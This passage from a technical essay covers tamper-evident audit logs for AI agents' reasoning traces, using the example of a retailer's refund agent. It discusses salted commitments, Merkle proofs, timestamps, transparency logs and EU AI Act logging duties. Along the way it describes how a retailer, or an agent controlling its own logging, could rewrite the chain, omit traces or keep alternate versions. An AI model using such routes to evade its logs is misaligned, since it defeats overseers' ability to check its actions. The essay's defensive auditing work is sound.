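The simplest version puts everything in one JSON record and hashes it once. The retailer then has to reveal the whole record to open any part of it. If the customer's lawyer asks only which rules applied, the retailer must also hand over the agent's reasoning or refuse.

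The alternative is to hash each input separately and then hash the results. For a trace T, rules R and context K, using the tagged formula D:

t = D("trace", T)  
r = D("rules", R)  
k = D("context", K)  
C = D("inputs", t ‖ r ‖ k)

The three hashes have equal lengths, so they can safely be joined without delimiters. The retailer can open the rules alone by revealing R, t and k. The lawyer computes r from R, combines it with t and k, and checks the result against C, without seeing the trace or the conversation. The combined hash also ties the inputs to one another. Without it, the retailer could pair the trace from one ticket with the rules from another, and each would still match its own hash.

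Garden describes Mnemom's records as having separate hashes for the reasoning block, the card of rules, the declared values and the context, plus a combined commitment. An auditor given all of them should recompute the combined value rather than assume it agrees with the rest. In Zhou's tests, the checking software at first accepted five validly signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they were supposed to describe, because it never compared the copied fields.

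Some programs sort the component hashes before joining them, so that the inputs can arrive in any order. This is safe only if the components are tagged. Otherwise, swapping the trace and the context leaves the combined hash unchanged, and the retailer could present the customer's words as the agent's reasoning.

Hashing the inputs separately reveals more than hashing them together. If two tickets used the same card of rules, anyone who sees both records will notice the repeated hash. An outsider may also identify a short or standard input by hashing likely guesses. A secret salt for each input would prevent this guessing.

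### Text and token IDs

Someone who wants to repeat a model's run needs more than the text, because the model works with token IDs, the numbers of the text fragments in its vocabulary, and the same text can correspond to several sequences of them. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the vLLM website by the team behind Microsoft Research's training software Agent Lightning, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". When software later converts the text back to tokens, it may choose "HAV" and "ING".

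Dong and Qin (2026) explain in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that a model assigns different probabilities to different token sequences for the same text. An auditor who rebuilds the tokens from the text may therefore give the model a different input, or fail to reproduce the recorded output, even though the text is unchanged.

Converting tokens to text and back changes few of them, but a longer text is more likely to contain at least one change. When Dong and Qin converted the outputs of four models to text and back, at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting, but up to 5.2% of outputs contained a change. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a higher figure from Yan and Murawaki for an older model, Llama 2 7B. Typically under 0.3% of tokens were affected, but 33.6% of 200-token texts were. Reasoning traces are often much longer. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance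 of changing, independently of the others, a 5,000-token trace would have about a 39% chance of containing a change.

Control tokens, which are reserved tokens that mark, for example, where a new part of the conversation begins, create a further ambiguity. A customer can type the characters that spell a control token, and the text will look the same as the real one. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a model wrote a control token at the wrong point and it leaked into the decoded text. When the server rebuilt the conversation for the next request, the marker came back as ordinary text tokens. A hash of the text would be the same whether the marker was a control token or ordinary text, although the model would have received different inputs.

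Tool calls and message formatting can also change the tokens. According to the Agent Lightning team, software that reads a tool call and writes it out again may change its spacing or correct its errors. Programs may also use slightly different templates to turn a list of messages into the single sequence the model reads.

The remedy is to save the token IDs during the run. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has offered a setting that returns the exact IDs of both the prompt and the output. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes an agent-training system that uses token IDs as the canonical representation and passes them along unchanged, tokenizing only new messages.

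A retailer that runs an open-weight model can also commit to the token IDs of its raw trace. It should commit to them as a JSON list, because IDs 12 and 345 joined without a separator look the same as 123 and 45. The record also has to identify the exact vocabulary, so that the auditor can convert the IDs to text and check that the text matches the trace a person would read. With a commercial model, only the provider can record the token IDs of the raw trace.

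## Salting the hash so that it cannot be guessed

A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text, and much of the retailer's record is easy to guess. The card of rules may be a standard document, the verdict has only three possible values, and an agent that handles routine tickets writes similar text many times a day. The usual remedy is to hash each text together with a secret random salt.

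### Guessing the text behind a hash

Suppose the reasoning summary for a small refund always takes this form:

"Customer reports [fault] in [product]. A partial refund of [amount] is reasonable."

If the retailer sells 1,000 products, the agent recognises 100 kinds of fault, and refunds run from 0.01 to 100.00, there are 1,000 × 100 × 10,000 possible summaries, or one billion. An attacker who knows the form can hash them all and compare the results with the hash in the record. A fast graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so this takes a tenth of a second. The attacker then knows what the customer bought, what was wrong with it and how much the retailer refunded.

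A long raw trace has far too many possible wordings for this attack to work, but an attacker may already know most of the text. If the retailer releases a trace with the customer's name blacked out, a reader can try names in the gap until the hash matches. If a provider returned an unsalted hash of each raw trace, a rival trying to reconstruct the traces could use the hashes to check its results.

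Unsalted hashes also leak information without any guessing. If two customers compare their records and find the same hash, they know the agent's reasoning was the same in both cases, word for word. Anyone who sees the whole log can count how often each hash occurs, which could help an auditor spot stock reasoning. Once the retailer salts its hashes, the auditor has to open a sample of records and compare the texts instead.

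With a random 256-bit salt, the attacker has to guess the salt as well as the summary. Testing one summary with every possible salt would take 2²⁵⁶ hashes, or more than 10⁵⁹ years at the same speed. Identical summaries also get unrelated hashes, because each has its own salt.

### Binding and hiding

*Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) defines a commitment scheme as a procedure with two stages, committing and opening. The retailer commits to a text x by picking a random salt s and publishing the salted hash c = H(s ‖ x). It opens the commitment by revealing s and x.

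The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly produce a commitment and open it to two different texts. It is hiding if others can learn nothing about the text from the commitment.

Binding depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. To open c to two different texts, each with its own salt, the retailer would have to find such a pair. The best general method is to compute hashes until two match. Among n hashes there are about n²/2 pairs, and each has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so the retailer would need about 2¹²⁸ hashes. That would take about 10²¹ years on the attacker's graphics card. Choosing its own salts does not reduce the retailer's work.

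The salt needs a fixed length, for the same reason that joined fields need clear boundaries. Suppose the committed trace begins "Not eligible for a refund." If the salt could have any length, the retailer could claim that "Not " was the end of the salt and that the trace begins "eligible for a refund," and the hash would still match.

Hiding the text requires a further assumption, because a collision-resistant function can still leak part of its input, as Halevi and Micali point out. For example, if a version of SHA-256 added the last letter of the input to the end of the hash, collisions would be at least as hard to find, but anyone could read that letter. A designer who relies on a salted hash therefore assumes that SHA-256 reveals nothing useful about the text while the salt is secret. Cryptographers often justify this assumption by treating the hash function as if it gave a random output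 for each new input.

Even then, the hiding would not be perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could count how many salts turn each candidate text into c. With a 256-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, a wrong text has one matching salt on average, but about 37% of wrong texts have none, and the attacker could rule those out. Nobody can do this in practice.

Halevi and Micali designed a scheme that needs no assumption beyond collision resistance:

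1. Hash the text to get m = H(x).
2. Pick a random string r, about six times as long as m, and compute y = H(r).
3. Pick a random table A of zeros and ones, and choose b so that A·r + b = m in binary arithmetic.
4. Publish A, b and y, and keep x and r.

To open the commitment, the retailer reveals x and r, and the auditor checks both hashes and the equation. The retailer would need a collision in one of the two hashes to open it to a different text. The text stays hidden because y is much shorter than r and leaves most of r undetermined, so A·r is close to random and masks m. For a hash of k bits, the probability distributions of the commitments to any two texts differ by less than 2⁻ᵏ. If A has a pattern that lets it be written compactly, a commitment based on SHA-256 takes about 288 bytes, compared with 32 for a salted hash. The difference in size is small, but the salted hash is simpler,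 and the designs discussed below use it despite its additional assumption.

### A separate salt for each part

If the retailer uses one salt for the whole record and hands over that salt with a partly blacked-out trace, the reader can again guess the missing words and check each guess against the hash. The retailer can avoid this by dividing the record into entries and giving each its own salt and hash.

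An existing internet standard works this way. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, describe SD-JWT, a format for digital credentials such as proof of identity. An issuer signs a document that contains hashes of facts about a person. The person, called the holder, can then reveal some of the facts to a verifier and keep the rest hidden. The standard's example of one such fact is:

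```
["_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es", "family_name", "Möbius"]
```

The first item in the list is the salt. The issuer converts the whole list to a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, hashes the string with SHA-256, and puts the hash in the signed document. To reveal the surname, the holder sends the string to the verifier, who hashes it and looks for the result in the document. The format needs no canonical form because the holder keeps the exact string that was hashed.

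Fett and colleagues require a new, independent salt for every fact, because otherwise revealing one fact could help a verifier guess another. They recommend at least 128 random bits for each salt. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which an attacker can find from an unsalted hash by trying each age. That takes at most 83 attempts, and finding the analyser's verdict the same way would take at most three.

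The number of hashes can also reveal information. If the retailer's record has an extra entry only when the analyser raised a concern, anyone can identify those tickets by counting the hashes. SD-JWT allows the issuer to add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no fact. It also requires the issuer to hide the original order of named facts, for example by shuffling their hashes. The retailer could shuffle its entries too, if it numbers the reasoning steps.

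The retailer needs a collision-resistant hash function, meaning one for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. The retailer makes its own hashes and opens them later, so if collisions were easy to find, it could prepare an honest trace and an innocent-looking one with the same hash before publishing anything. Fett and colleagues treat collision resistance as advisable but not essential for SD-JWT, because the issuer makes the hashes and a dishonest holder would have to find a second input that matches a hash someone else chose.

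### Where the salts come from

The simplest method is to generate a random salt for each entry and store every salt. A million tickets with ten entries each would need 320 megabytes of 32-byte salts, so storage space is rarely a reason to choose another method. Backing up millions of separate secrets and keeping each matched to the right entry is harder than finding space for them.

A keyed hash replaces the salts with one secret key. HMAC, the standard method, mixes the key into the hash of every text, so an attacker without the key cannot test guesses. But identical texts still give identical hashes unless the retailer adds something unique, such as the ticket number. To check one record, the auditor also needs the key, and could then use it to test guesses against all the others. A keyed hash is therefore better suited to a retailer checking its own files than to one that has to open individual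 records to outsiders.

The retailer can instead use the key to derive the salts:

salt = HMAC(master key, ticket number and entry number)

A retailer can derive every salt from one master key, store only that key, and reveal one salt without exposing the key or any other salt. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar step to mark an AI agent's long-term memory so that its owner can later prove where the memory came from. For each decision about what to store, the software derives a value from a secret key and the context, then hashes that value together with the decision. The value also guides the choice between equally suitable memories, so hiding text is not its main purpose. A retailer that copied this method would have to include something unique in each calculation, because identical contexts would otherwise produce the same salt.

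A thief who copies a master key can compute every salt, and a retailer that loses the key cannot open any of its commitments. The retailer also cannot delete the salt of a single ticket, since anyone with the master key can compute it again. The software can avoid these problems by generating a random key for each ticket and deriving the salts for that ticket's entries from it. The retailer then has to keep only one secret per ticket, and can delete it without affecting other tickets.

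The salt has to be unpredictable, whatever the method. The time of the refund would be useless as a salt because it is already in the record.

### Who keeps the salt

Websites that store hashed passwords normally keep each salt next to its hash. The salt forces an attacker to work on each password separately, even if the attacker can see it. But a salt that hides a reasoning trace must stay secret until the retailer opens the commitment, so the retailer should store it privately with the trace and leave it out of the record that outsiders receive.

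If a salt leaks, the commitment hides no more than an unsalted hash would. An attacker can again guess the templated summary in a tenth of a second, though a long and varied trace is still too hard to guess. The commitment remains binding, because binding does not depend on keeping the salt secret.

If the retailer loses a salt, nobody can check the trace against the commitment, even if the trace survives. A dishonest retailer could therefore delete the salt and claim to have lost it. Losing 32 bytes looks more like an accident than losing an entire trace, and the auditor could not tell whether the loss was deliberate. The fair response is to treat the trace as unverified, as if the retailer had never committed to it.

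An outside custodian could hold a copy of the salt from the start, but could then test guesses against the published hash. To prevent this, the retailer can split the salt s between two custodians. It gives one a random value a and the other b = s ⊕ a, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Together the custodians can recover s as a ⊕ b, but neither value alone reveals anything about it. This protects against accidental loss better than against fraud. The custodians cannot check the salt without the trace, so a dishonest retailer could give them a wrong one. It could also delete the trace.

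### Deleting the text and the salt

The trace of the disputed refund contains personal data, so the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, limits how long the retailer may keep it. When the retailer has to erase the trace, it may be unable to erase the hash, especially if it published the hash on a blockchain, a shared database designed so that nobody can change old entries without being noticed.

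The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats a salted or keyed hash of personal data as personal data too in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Once the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) deletes the salt or key, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", provided the salt was good and nobody has broken the hash function or obtained the salt or key. According to the guidelines, an unsalted hash is generally insufficient for a public blockchain.

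The retailer therefore has to delete both the text and the salt, including copies in backups and those held by custodians and auditors. If the salt survives, anyone who has it can still test guesses about the customer against the hash. Deleting both does not automatically make the rest of the record anonymous, because a ticket number or exact time next to the hash may still identify the customer. The EDPB accepts data that remains on a blockchain only if nobody can identify the person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

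The leftover hash can still be useful. The EDPB describes an "anonymised transaction" that has lost its meaning but still lets others verify the remaining entries. Each record in the retailer's log includes the hash of the previous record, so the retailer can keep the hash but erase one customer's trace and salt without breaking the chain.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a log of AI agents' actions that replaces sensitive values with hash commitments, and presents this as a way to meet the GDPR's requirement to minimise personal data. The log does hold less readable data, but to disclose a value later, someone has to keep it and its salt, and the GDPR applies to that storage too. The hashes also need unpredictable salts, because values such as refund amounts are easy to guess.

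The EDPB is more confident about perfectly hiding commitments. It says in its guidelines that once the controller deletes the data and the secret value used to commit to it, the commitment is useless and nobody can recover or even recognise the original data. A salted SHA-256 hash is not perfectly hiding, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could still rule out some texts.

Pedersen's scheme, one of the earlier designs that Halevi and Micali compare with their own, does meet it. To commit to a number m, such as a hash of the trace, the retailer picks a secret random number r and computes

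C = gᵐ · hʳ mod p

where g, h and the large prime p are public. For every possible m there is some r that gives the same C, so C fits every text equally well. Binding depends on the difficulty of working out which power of g equals h. A large quantum computer could do this, and a retailer that had one could open C to any text it liked. No scheme can offer perfect hiding and perfect binding together, because if a commitment fits every text, a committer with unlimited computing power can find an opening for each.

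The choice between Pedersen's scheme and a salted hash depends on whether hiding or binding has to last longer. A hash on a public blockchain may stay there for decades, while the retailer might expect disputes to end within a few years. Pedersen's scheme would then suit it better, because hiding has to last indefinitely and binding only until the last dispute. If the retailer can delete its hashes, a salted hash is simpler, with little loss of protection. The EDPB advises against putting even hashed personal data on a blockchain, but it accepts a keyed hash or a commitment where a controller needs to put something there.

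Erasure can also destroy evidence. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for legal claims, so the retailer may keep the disputed trace after the customer complains. It is harder to deal with a retailer that deletes an awkward trace just before the complaint arrives and cites privacy. If the retailer had to fix a retention period in advance and log each deletion with its date, the auditor could check whether it deleted this trace on schedule or singled it out.

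## Proving when a trace was recorded and that none is missing

The record of the disputed refund is dated, but if nobody else held the hash, the retailer could have backdated the record. The retailer could also have left an awkward trace out of its log from the start. The auditor needs to know when the retailer made each hash and whether any traces are missing.

### Linking each record to the one before

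A hash chain fixes the order of a log's records by including each record's hash in the next record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides which actions an AI agent may take. The system adds a record to its log as follows.

1. Give the record the next number, n.
2. Fetch the previous record's hash, or a fixed starting value if this is the first record.
3. Write the record's contents in a canonical form.
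4. Hash all three together and store the result with the record.

As a formula:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ contentsₙ)

Suppose the refund is record 42 of 1,000 and the retailer changes the verdict in that record. The contents no longer match the stored hash, h₄₂. If the retailer replaces h₄₂, record 43 fails the check, because its hash depends on the old value. Repairing record 43 breaks record 44, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting record 42 breaks the same link and leaves a gap in the record numbers.

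But the retailer can quickly recompute every hash from record 42 onwards. *Inference Receipts* (Invariant Systems, 2026) reports making 168,860 chained records a second on consumer hardware, so a chain of a million records would take about six seconds. Signing the records does not help if the retailer holds the signing key. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the first 41 records are a valid chain on their own.

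An outsider can prevent all of this by holding a single hash. If the auditor has held h₁₀₀₀ since the day the retailer computed it, the retailer cannot change or remove any of the first 1,000 records without causing a mismatch.

### A draft standard for agent logs

A chain protects only the data that goes into its hashes. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard archive file for an agent's session, containing a chained log, an optional digital signature and a small program that checks the log. Each hash covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, name of the tool, cost, time and previous hash. The log also contains the tool's inputs and outputs, but Stone leaves them out of the hash so that software can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain.

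The retailer could therefore change the refund amount in the tool's inputs from 12.50 to 25.00, and the checking program would still report the session as "intact and unmodified". Adding a salted hash of the inputs and outputs to each row would prevent this. The format also has no field for a reasoning trace, so the retailer would have to add one and include the trace's hash in the chain. An auditor should obtain the checking program separately, because a dishonest retailer could put a rigged copy in the archive.

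AIVS is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Stone submitted version 00 in March 2026. Version 01 is dated 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. The draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard, and publication under its intended status, "informational", would not make it one. The IETF's record for version 00 lists no publication stream and gives its state as "I-D Exists", meaning only that the draft exists.

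W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group, which Stone co-chairs, treats version 1.0 of AIVS as a starting point for discussion. Soon after the group began, the other chair, Newton, wrote in a mailing-list message that the group had not yet ratified a file format.

### Showing one record without the rest

To check record 42 against h₁₀₀₀, the auditor has to recompute every later hash, which requires data from 958 other records. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the agent's trace for the refund has eight steps. The retailer salts and hashes each step, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

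```
                    root
               /            \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
      / \       / \      / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

To show step three, the retailer reveals the step's text, salt and position, along with the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes the hashes up the tree.

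1. Hash the text and salt to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof, and it keeps the other seven steps hidden because the auditor sees only hashes of them. A million records fit in a tree with 20 levels of pairing, so a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds just one more hash.

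The auditor can also use a tree to check that the retailer has only added to the log. Suppose the auditor received h1234 after the fourth step and the full root after the eighth. The retailer provides h5678, and the auditor checks that h1234 and h5678 together give the new root. If they do, the first four steps must be the same in both versions. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) calls this a consistency proof and gives a method for trees of any size. A proof for a million records takes at most 21 hashes.

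### The flaw of duplicating the last record

Three records cannot form two pairs, so some software copies the last one. Bitcoin's software did this, and Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, explained why it was dangerous. For records a, b and c, the root is

H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ c))

A list with the four records a, b, c and c has the same root as a list with just a, b and c. An attacker could take a valid Bitcoin block (a batch of transactions), repeat some of its transactions without changing the root, and send the result to another computer on the network. That computer would reject the altered block and record its hash as invalid. When the valid block arrived with the same hash, the computer would ignore it and could be unable to move past that point in the chain. This flaw, catalogued as CVE-2012-2459, did not involve a weakness in the hash function. Bitcoin's developers fixed it by making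 the software reject blocks with duplicate transactions before storing them.

The retailer could exploit the same flaw if its log ended with the partial refund. It could open the root as a log with two identical refunds and claim it had paid the customer twice.

Laurie and colleagues designed the tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Their method never copies a record. It divides a list of n records at the largest power of two smaller than n, so three records become a group of two and a group of one:

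H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ c)

Here a, b and c stand for the hashes of the records. Adding a second copy of the third record, which makes the list a, b, c, c, would change the right half to H(c ‖ c) and therefore change the root. The method also puts a 0x00 byte before each record and a 0x01 byte before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

Some 2026 designs still copy the last entry. Beshane's prototype removes the ambiguity by signing the number of records along with the root and checking every proof against that number. Including a sequence number in each hashed record also helps, because a copied record would repeat its number. Stone's format includes an optional tree for web pages that has neither protection. It numbers the pages but leaves the numbers out of the hashes, and the signature does not cover the page count.

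### Getting a date from an outsider

The retailer can get a trustworthy date for its root from a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs hashes together with the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the procedure.

1. The retailer sends the authority a hash. The authority never sees the records.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token.
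3. The retailer checks the token and stores it with the log.

An auditor who later checks the token knows that the hash existed by the stated time. One token for a root dates every record in the tree. The auditor has to trust the authority's clock and signing key, because a corrupt authority or a thief with its key could backdate a token. Racioppi plans to use "qualified" timestamps from regulated European providers, which would give the roots a legal presumption of integrity under EU law.

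A token shows only the latest date the record could have been made. To establish an earliest date too, the retailer can include the newest token in its next record. Nobody can predict the authority's signature, so the retailer must have made that record after receiving the token, though the text inside the record could be older.

Timestamps cannot show that the retailer committed to only one version of the trace. Adams and colleagues forbid the timestamping authority to name the requester in the token, and the retailer can keep any token private. A dishonest retailer could have a language model write an innocent version of every trace, timestamp the real and innocent versions on the same day, and choose which one to show after a complaint.

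### Public logs and conflicting roots

A transparency log makes a second version easier to find. It is a public list that its operator can only add to, and it is usually run by someone other than the people who submit entries. If the retailer has to publish all its roots in one log under its own name, the auditor can look for two roots covering the same tickets. In Certificate Transparency, the log also gives each submitter a signed timestamp when it accepts an entry. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator cannot provide it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

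The operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing the customer one with the real root and the auditor one with a substitute. Each version would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, leave the remedy to other work, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

People who receive roots can catch a cheating operator by comparing them. If the operator signed two different roots for the same number of records, those roots prove that it cheated. If the numbers of records differ, the recipients can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which an operator that cheated cannot produce. But this works only if the customer and the auditor know to compare their roots.

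Witnesses can make the comparison in advance. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the runs of AI agents, adopts a method in which several independent witnesses sign each new root before anyone accepts it. An honest witness remembers the last root it signed and asks for proof that the new one extends it, so it will not sign both versions.

*AIREP* (2026), which describes a protocol for recording AI decisions, warns that a witness may be compromised or collude with the operator. Requiring more signatures reduces this risk. If the auditor accepts a root only with signatures from four of five witnesses, any two conflicting roots must share at least three signers, so the operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get both accepted.

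### Anchoring a root on a blockchain

A public blockchain can hold the root if the retailer, the customer and the auditor never agreed on a log or timestamp authority. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that collects records into numbered batches and publishes one value for each:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ₋₁ is the value for the previous batch, so removing a whole batch breaks the chain. If the same account publishes two values for one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour. On a test network, the researchers estimated that 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per published value.

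The auditor has to trust the network, rather than any one company, to remain available and not to rewrite its history. However, many of the cheaper networks rely on a single operator to put transactions in order, and that operator could delay a root. The auditor also has to know in advance which account belongs to the retailer, because a retailer with two accounts could publish a different history from each and later acknowledge only one.

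The date on the blockchain is again the latest date on which the record could have been made. Brömme adds that the order in which hashes appear on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays rather than the order of events. The retailer should therefore number its records before publishing anything.

All these methods leave a gap between the refund and the next published root. If the retailer publishes a root every hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite or drop the trace, and so does an agent that has broken into the logging system. Publishing more often shortens the gap but costs more.

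### Traces missing from the log

Suppose the retailer's software never recorded the trace behind the refund. In its log, record 41 covers the previous ticket and record 42 covers the next one. The record numbers have no gap, every hash matches, and the root has been on a blockchain for six months. The methods above expose the removal of a record only if that record was in the log when an outsider received the root.

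Writers on agent logs use "completeness" to mean different things. In a draft, Stone claims it only in the sense that nobody has inserted or deleted rows in the finished chain, and concedes that an agent in control of its own logging could build a false but consistent chain from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues use it to mean that every event reaches the recorder, which they expressly do not promise. Their recorder also deliberately omits reasoning traces, partly for privacy and partly because providers' contracts may prohibit logging them.

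Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting history that they introduced, with no false alarms. Recording added a median of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. Invariant Systems reports detecting all 1,200 of its tampering attempts, with an overhead below 0.006% of the model's running time. A sound hash function should give perfect detection, so these tests mainly confirm that the software works. The events must also be recorded honestly, which Invariant Systems states as an assumption of its design.

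To find a missing trace, the auditor needs a list of events from someone else. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. One email appears in the gateway's log and in the agent's log, where a user seems to have confirmed it, but the server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would require evidence that the gateway recorded every email and that each one had an approval.

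In the retailer's case, the auditor could use the payment company's list of refunds in the same way as the gateway's log. A refund on the list with no matching trace in the retailer's log suggests that a trace was left out. A logged refund that the payment company never processed suggests that the trace was invented or the payment failed. But the list doesn't cover customers whom the agent refused, because refusals involve no payment. To check those, the auditor could compare the log with the retailer's list of closed tickets or, better, with the provider's record of requests from the retailer's account.

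The agent could also bypass the logging software. Racioppi's design routes every tool call through a proxy that logs it, and the tools accept connections only from that proxy. This should capture every call to those tools, although the paper describes planned tests, not results. The proxy would not capture the reasoning unless the retailer also routed the agent's requests to the model through it.

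### Receipts before actions and counters for requests

A receipt lets an outsider prove that a record should exist. Beshane's prototype can write a decision to disk before releasing it, then return a signed receipt with the record's hash and number. If the retailer's payment system requires a receipt before it acts, the agent cannot pay first and log the decision later. The retailer could also send the receipt to the customer. If the retailer later failed to produce that record with an inclusion proof, the customer could show the auditor that the record was missing.

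In Beshane's test on an Apple M4 Pro computer running four parallel workers, waiting for the disk before returning a receipt raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A customer whose agent takes several seconds to answer would not notice the delay, but the lower throughput could be a problem for a very large service. Adding workers did not help, because the software has to write records one at a time to keep them in order. Without the wait, a crash can destroy a record after the agent has acted, so the software notes on the receipt that the record is not yet safely stored.

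The retailer signs these receipts itself, so it can avoid creating evidence by never issuing one. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a different arrangement: when an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt and submits it to public logs. The payment company could then provide evidence of the refund even if the retailer controlled the agent and all its records. This fails if every service the agent used colludes with the retailer. A receipt proves that the agent called the service but doesn't show what the agent was thinking.

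A counter can reveal missing reasoning if someone outside the retailer controls it. Suppose the provider numbered every response to the retailer's account and signed the number along with the response. If the log contained responses 1,041 and 1,043, the auditor would know to ask for 1,042. The auditor would also need the latest number from the provider, because otherwise the retailer could drop responses from the end. If the retailer's logging software assigned the numbers instead, an unlogged response would never receive one, so there would be no gap for the auditor to find.

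A gap can have an innocent cause, such as a lost connection or a crash, so the retailer should record failed requests under their numbers too. Beshane's software stops when it cannot write a record, rather than skipping a number and continuing. That protects the log, but a full disk would stop the agent from handling tickets.

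## Opening all, part or none of the trace in an audit

Record 42 contains a salted hash of the agent's reasoning trace, and an outsider has held the root of the log since the day of the refund. When the auditor examines the disputed refund, the retailer can reveal the whole trace, reveal part of it or refuse.

### A full opening

A full opening takes four steps.

1. The auditor gets the root and its timestamp from the outsider, then asks the retailer for record 42.
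2. The retailer sends the record, the trace, the salt and a Merkle proof that the record belongs to the root. It also names the tag and the canonical form it used.
3. The auditor hashes the tag, salt and text on their own computer: c′ = SHA-256(tag ‖ 0x00 ‖ salt ‖ text).
4. The auditor compares c′ with the hash in the record and checks the Merkle proof against the root.

A match shows that the trace existed in exactly this form by the date of the timestamp. The auditor can quote the trace in a finding, and the retailer cannot later claim that the real one was different. The retailer can also no longer deny a leak, because anyone who obtains the text, the salt and the record can repeat the check. It may therefore want the auditor to agree in writing to delete the salt after the case ends.

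If the hashes don't match, the retailer may have altered the trace or sent the salt of a different entry, or a program may have changed the line endings or replaced one form of ë with the other. The auditor can try the likely variants without helping a dishonest retailer. A wrong text has about 1 chance in 2²⁵⁶ of matching, so even a million attempts would practically never produce a false match. If a variant matches, it is the committed text, and the auditor should read that version.

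If nothing matches the commitment, the auditor has no verified trace and can't tell whether a fault or a forgery is the cause. Opening other records can help distinguish the two. If 200 randomly chosen records match and only the disputed one fails, a random fault is unlikely, because a fault that spoiled one record in a hundred would have had a 1% chance of spoiling this one.

### When the retailer refuses

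The retailer can refuse to open the commitment, but it cannot claim that no trace ever existed or offer a new one. The auditor still has to decide how much to infer from the refusal.

How strongly a refusal to open a trace suggests that the trace is damaging depends on how often the retailer refuses for innocent reasons, such as a customer's privacy or a confidentiality clause in the provider's contract. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disputed traces would damage the retailer, and it refuses to open all 100. If it also refuses to open 5% of the 900 harmless ones, it refuses 145 times, and 69% of its refusals conceal a damaging trace. If it refuses to open half of the harmless ones, the figure falls to 18%. A retailer that often refuses on principle can therefore conceal damaging traces without its refusals being strong evidence against it.

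A contract can limit refusals to open the trace by listing the permitted grounds and setting a deadline for opening. It can also set the consequence of a failure to open, for example that the parties will treat the refund decision as unsupervised. If only the provider can decrypt the trace, the retailer needs a matching clause in its contract with the provider. Otherwise, the retailer may promise an opening that it cannot deliver.

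The contract can also require regular test openings to detect lost traces and salts before they are needed in a dispute. If 5% of the traces had gone missing, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers of those systems to keep the resulting logs, to the extent that they control them, for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to guidance from the appliedAI Institute.

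These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

The refund agent may never fall under these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields, and a refund for a faulty purchase does not obviously belong to any of them. An agent that screened job applicants would be more likely to fall under the rules.

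Even for a high-risk agent, the Act would leave gaps. A retailer that builds an agent and runs it under its own name can count as a provider under the Act, but the duty to keep logs covers only those under its control, and the raw trace of a commercial model is on another company's servers. The customer in the refund case complains after six months, when a retailer that kept its logs for the minimum period could already have deleted them. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept, but they don't give the customer a right to read them or require a hash that would reveal edits.

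### Measuring how much the auditor has received

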